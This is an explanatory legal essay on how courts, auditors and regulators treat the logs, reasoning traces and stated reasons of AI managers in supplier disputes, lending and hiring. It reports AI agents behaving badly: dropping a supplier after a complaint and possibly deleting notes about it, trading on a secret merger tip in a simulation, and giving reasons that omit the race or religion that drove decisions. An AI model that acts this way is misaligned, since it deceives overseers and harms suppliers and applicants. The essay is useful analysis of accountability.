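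The Post Office prosecutions showed that faulty computer records can lead to wrongful convictions. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, reported shortfalls in the accounts of local post offices. UK courts convicted more than 900 of the people who ran them, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions. In 2019, the High Court found that defects in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 and strongly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with the system. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

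A defendant could in theory have rebutted the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. Supplier A would be in a similar position, since it has no access to the AI manager, its prompts or its notes.

The 2024 Act quashed convictions without changing the presumption. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat evidence produced by software. Reform of the criminal rules wouldn't directly help A, whose claim would be civil. English civil courts admit hearsay under the Civil Evidence Act 1995 and consider its reliability when deciding how much weight to give it, so a dispute over a trace would mostly be about weight from the start.

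English criminal law deals with machine output more directly. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a machine's account of a fact depends on information from a person, the party relying on it has to prove that the information was accurate. If an AI manager's log reported late deliveries based on dates typed in by a clerk, a prosecutor relying on the log would have to prove that the dates were accurate. The section was not written for a model's account of its own reasons, which may depend on information from thousands of people without depending on any particular person.

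Horizon was malfunctioning when it reported a false shortfall, but an AI manager can give a false reason while all its software works as designed. Neither the presumption nor its repeal would therefore settle A's main question.

### Preserving and obtaining the records

These arguments matter only if the trace still exists. In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant records once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. For the manufacturer, that is probably no later than May, when A's lawyer writes. By then, a provider with a 30-day retention period has normally deleted its copy of the March trace. A could argue that the duty began in March, because the manufacturer's AI manager had read the complaint and then dropped the supplier that made it. A court would have to decide whether information that only the software had is enough to show that the manufacturer reasonably anticipated a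 lawsuit.

Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act when electronic records are permanently lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to cure the harm. The most severe measures, such as telling jurors they may presume the lost record was unfavourable, require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the record.

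An AI manager complicates the duty to preserve evidence in two ways. First, firms normally tell employees to stop deleting documents when a dispute begins, but an AI manager may rewrite its own notes every day as part of its work. A notice to staff won't stop that, so the firm would have to copy the notes and prevent the manager from changing the originals. Second, if the manager deletes its note about the complaint after reading the lawyer's letter, it is unclear whose intention the court should consider. If only a person's intention counts, a firm could escape the most severe sanctions because nobody told the software to delete anything. A judge might still find that the firm failed to take reasonable steps by leaving the manager free to delete its notes.

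A can ask the manufacturer for records within its "possession, custody, or control", including the action log, saved prompts, summaries and notes. The manufacturer also possesses the encrypted block, but A couldn't read it. Whether the manufacturer controls the readable version could depend on its contract with the provider. If the manufacturer has no right to demand the text, A may have to subpoena the provider, which could object to the cost or claim that raw reasoning is a trade secret.

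Courts have already ordered an AI company to keep and produce logs on a large scale. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, in copyright cases brought by *The New York Times* and others. OpenAI's continuing duty to do so ended in September. The court later ordered it to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. These were users' conversations rather than the reasoning of business agents, and OpenAI was the defendant. A supplier suing a customer over a single order would have a weaker case for imposing such a burden.

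The request should include the saved context, because without it A can't show that the AI manager had the complaint email. Baker Botts reports that only a handful of US courts have considered which of an expert witness's AI prompts can enter the record, and that they have applied existing rules. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes more specific rules proposed in Ontario, which would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. The Toronto Lawyers' Association has questioned whether the province needs special rules.

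A could also ask for access to the AI manager itself. The US rules on document requests allow a party to "test, or sample" electronic information as well as copy it, and A's lawyer could argue that this includes rerunning the March decision with and without the email. The manufacturer would probably object that a rerun goes beyond producing a record and would expose its other suppliers' prices. If the provider still offers the model, a judge could limit the test to one saved file and have a neutral expert run it.

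## Duties to keep records and to give true reasons

Most of a firm's decisions never lead to a lawsuit, but many are subject to rules about records or reasons. Some rules require firms to log events, and professional standards set out how far auditors should rely on a company's own information. Under other laws, whether a decision is legal depends on the actual reason for it, so a firm can break them even if it has kept every log.

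### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging rules apply to systems the act classes as high-risk. These include AI used to hire or dismiss people or to judge whether a person is creditworthy, but not AI used to choose suppliers. The manufacturer's AI purchasing manager would therefore be outside the rules, while an AI manager that screened job or loan applicants would generally be covered.

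*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system becomes risky or changes substantially, and help its provider and user monitor it. For certain biometric systems, the article also lists minimum contents, such as the times of each use and the people who checked a match. It has no such list for hiring or lending systems, and it does not mention reasons for decisions.

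A lender might therefore log the time, the application and the outcome, and argue that this is enough. A regulator could reply that monitoring a lending system for discrimination also requires knowing what information it used. Either way, a log could comply without a reasoning trace, but a trace might not be enough by itself because it can leave out tool calls.

*Article 19* of the AI Act, as reproduced on the law firm site activeMind.legal, requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its logs for at least six months. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* puts the same duty on the deployer, the firm that uses the system. Other laws can change the period, and financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. An AI-run lender could be both provider and deployer, because the definition of a provider quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's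 *Article 12* includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name.

Both duties cover only logs under the firm's control. The raw trace of a rented model is stored on the model company's computers, so the firm probably doesn't have to keep it. The firm controls any summaries and encrypted blocks it has saved, but the act doesn't specify whether these count as logs.

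None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes took effect on July 27, 2026.

The Omnibus also preserves an exception for older systems. If a private lender puts its AI manager into service before December 2027, the act's rules for high-risk systems will apply only if the lender later significantly changes the design. Replacing the underlying model might be such a change.

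### Electronic records at US brokers

US brokers must follow stricter rules on storage. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once required them to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, they can instead keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, from which they can re-create the original record. The trail must identify the individual who made a change, if there is one, but there may be none when an AI manager made the change.

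A broker must keep ledgers and other core accounts for six years, and many other records, including orders and business communications, for three years. The broker's system must also check automatically that it stores records completely and accurately, though the check can't detect an event that nobody recorded.

A companion rule, 17a-3, specifies which records a broker must create. For a customer's order, these include the terms, the account, the times and whether the broker used its own discretion, but not why the broker chose the trade. If a broker's agent traded on a secret merger tip, as Alpha did in the simulation, every field in the order record could still be correct.

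The duty to keep business communications, including internal ones, might cover some reasoning. Messages between two AI managers arguably qualify. The case for a reasoning trace is weaker, because the model doesn't send it to anyone. Brokers also don't generally have to write down their reasons for recommendations. When the SEC adopted its current standard for advice to retail customers in 2019, it chose not to require brokers to document the basis for every recommendation.

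### How auditors rank evidence

Auditors of companies listed in the US follow AS 1105, the evidence standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Auditors in many other countries follow ISA 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Both standards require evidence to be relevant, meaning that it relates to what the auditor is testing, and reliable, which depends on its source and how the auditor obtained it.

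The reasons for a transaction are irrelevant to most of an audit of financial statements. The manufacturer's auditor needs to know that the $400,000 purchase happened, that the amount is right and that the accounts omit no other purchases. ISA 315, another international standard, calls the first of these occurrence and the last completeness. Zhao and colleagues borrowed this distinction for claims about agents.

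Intentions matter under some accounting and auditing rules. Under US accounting rules, a company can keep changes in a bond's market price out of its accounts if it intends, and is able, to hold the bond until it matures. If an AI manages the portfolio, the AI's plans affect the figures. PCAOB standards require auditors to evaluate the business purpose of significant unusual transactions, because a transaction without a sensible purpose may be a sign of fraud.

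Both standards give general guidance on which evidence is more reliable. The last row comes from ISA 500 alone.

| More reliable | Less reliable | Example from the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| Information from a knowledgeable, independent source | The company's own information | The bank's payment record over the firm's action log |
| Company information with effective controls over it | Company information with weak controls | A log that the AI manager can't edit over one that it can |
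| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence the auditor obtains indirectly | The auditor's own re-run over the firm's description of one |
| Original documents | Copies and conversions | By analogy, the full trace over a summary |
| A written record from the time | A later spoken account | The March trace over the manager's answers in January |

Independent evidence ranks higher because an outsider usually has less interest in making the company look good, and the company has less opportunity to change the outsider's records. But under AS 1105 the source also has to be knowledgeable. The bank knows about the payment but not why the order was placed. The AI manager was closest to that decision but isn't independent, so no source for the reason behind the order is both knowledgeable and independent.

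The standards would therefore rank a trace above the AI manager's later report to the owner and below outside records. Its rank also depends on whether "source" means the trace's author or its holder. If OpenAI supplied the trace directly to the auditor, the firm would have had no chance to edit it, but the author would still be the firm's own AI manager.

AS 1105 requires auditors who use information produced by the company to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. They must also consider whether it is precise and detailed enough. ISA 500 has similar requirements. An auditor can check a table of late deliveries against delivery notes, but has no underlying document to check a stated reason against. A firm could create a useful control by regularly re-running a sample of decisions with the stated reason removed.

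The PCAOB has added a paragraph to AS 1105 on information that a company receives electronically from outside sources and passes to its auditor. It applies to audits of financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2025. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test whether the company changed it or test the company's controls over it. A reasoning summary from the model's provider could fall under this paragraph. Passing the test would show only that the company had handed over what the provider sent.

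Auditors have older methods for testing intentions. ISA 580, which covers written statements from management, suggests considering whether the company has carried out its stated intentions in the past, why it chose its course of action, whether it can follow that course and whether other evidence conflicts with its stated intentions. On the first point, an auditor could check how often the AI manager had sold bonds it said it would keep. AS 1105 doesn't allow auditors to rely on inquiry of company staff alone, and they should not rely on an AI manager's answers alone either.

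In 2022, the international auditing standards board proposed a revised ISA 500 that listed bias and credibility among the attributes of reliable information. These two attributes describe the weakness of a reasoning trace better than accuracy and completeness do. The board later moved the work into a broader project on audit evidence.

### The reasons a US lender must give

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. A lender that refuses a consumer a loan must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A reference to internal policy or a low credit score isn't specific enough.

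The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored", so the lender may not give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

To give true reasons, a lender with a statistically validated scoring system can compare the applicant's points for each factor with those of people who narrowly passed, and report the largest shortfalls. Regulation B calls every other system judgmental, and the reasons given under such a system must relate to the factors that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed.

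An AI manager that reads a loan file and replies in words is probably a judgmental system, but no person makes the decision and there are no points to compare. The lender might copy the stated reason from the trace or decision log into the notice. That would satisfy Regulation B only if the reason were true, and in the lending experiments, models cited debt when another fact had changed the result.

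The lender must also keep the application, the other recorded information it used and a copy of the notice, for 25 months in consumer cases. A saved trace might count as recorded information the lender used, although the regulation long predates such traces.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular stating that the complexity of an algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but this duty comes from the statute and the regulation, not from guidance. Its November 2025 proposal to revise Regulation B concerned other matters, mainly claims based on a policy's unequal effects, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programs.

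### False reasons for rejecting a job applicant

A US employer generally doesn't have to tell applicants why it rejected them. But if an applicant sues for discrimination and the employer gives a false reason, the jury can treat the falsehood as evidence of discrimination.

Many cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act follow the steps set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The applicant first shows basic facts, such as being qualified and being rejected while the employer kept looking. The employer must then produce evidence of a lawful reason for the rejection, but does not have to prove that it was the real one. A trace that records lack of experience as the reason could be enough if the court admits it. The applicant must then prove that the reason was a pretext for discrimination.

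In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that jurors who disbelieve the employer's reason may infer discrimination but don't have to. The Court added in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000) that the applicant's basic case and proof that the reason was false can be enough to support a finding of discrimination without further evidence. Many courts also treat a change of explanation as a sign of pretext, so a timestamped decision log can hurt an employer that later gives a different reason.

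Many federal courts accept a mistaken reason if the employer honestly believed it. This rule would make sense if an AI manager rejected a nurse because a database wrongly listed her license as expired. It is harder to apply to the models tested by Karvonen and Marks, whose decisions changed with race although their explanations never mentioned it. Nobody knows whether those models "believed" their explanations. A court might avoid the question by following *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), in which a federal appeals court held that Title VII can cover decisions based on stereotypes even if the employer didn't consciously intend to discriminate.

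Title VII also covers cases in which race was one motivating factor among several. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, it avoids damages, but a court can still find a violation and order it to change its practices. Under *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), an employee who claims retaliation must prove more, namely that the employer would not have acted as it did without the complaint. Re-running the AI manager's decision with the complaint removed tests almost exactly this.

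In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't need extra evidence to bring a claim. A white or male applicant could therefore challenge the hiring models, which favoured Black and female applicants, on the same terms as anyone else. Two justices also criticised the *McDonnell Douglas* sequence. An executive order from April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral policies with unequal effects, but it didn't cover claims about an employer's actual reasons.

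### The right to an explanation in the EU

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation from a firm that makes certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. A raw trace would be a poor explanation, since it can run to thousands of words and still leave out the main element.

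It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the act, and this article isn't in any of them. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as its start date, and A&O Shearman confirms that provisions the Omnibus didn't postpone apply from that day. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in a postponed section, so a lender could argue that no lending system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and that lawmakers didn't change the article's start date.

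Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about the logic of some fully automated decisions. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender could find this out by re-running its decision with the changed data.

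An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, acknowledges that it is questionable how much Article 86 adds to the GDPR, but argues that Article 86 can still be useful. It is likely to help when a person makes the final decision on an AI's advice, because the GDPR right is aimed at decisions without meaningful human involvement. From November 20, 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive also entitles borrowers to an explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness.

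### One refused loan

Suppose an AI-run lender refuses a woman a $15,000 loan. Its AI manager records that her debts are too high for her income and sends her a notice giving that reason. The decision log correctly lists her debts as 41% of her income. Her application also contains a sentence about her religion, which is not mentioned in the reasoning trace or the decision log.

The lender has kept a full record of the decision, including the application, the credit report, the prompt, the tool calls, the trace and the notice. An outside party holds a timestamped checkpoint, the credit bureau's records match the log and nobody has altered an entry. When an examiner re-runs the decision, the manager refuses the loan in 80 of 100 runs with the sentence about religion and in 24 of 100 without it. By the calculation used for the supplier, the probability that the sentence was necessary to the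 refusal is at least (0.80 − 0.24) / 0.80 = 0.70.

| Rule | What the file shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12, if an EU lender used the same system after December 2027 | The system logged each event automatically | Probably met |
| Article 26, for the same lender | The lender kept the logs for at least six months | Met |
| Regulation B's duty to keep records | The lender kept the application, the information it used and the notice | Met |
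| Regulation B's duty to give reasons | The notice omits a factor that probably decided the case | Probably broken |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Religion probably led to the refusal | Probably broken |

The debt ratio may have mattered too. If the manager would have approved her with lower debts, the notice gives one principal reason and omits another. If informal writing rather than religion had led to the refusal, as the lending experiments suggest it could, the lender might not have discriminated unlawfully, but a notice citing only debt would still have been inaccurate.

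Regulation B excuses some inadvertent errors in notices, including computer malfunctions, if the lender had reasonable procedures to avoid them. The lender might claim this excuse, but the software read the file and wrote a reason, as it was built to do. The lender's case would also be weak if it had never tested whether those reasons were true. Adding religion to the notice wouldn't solve the problem, because the notice would then be accurate but would admit discrimination. The lender would have to decide the application again without the sentence.
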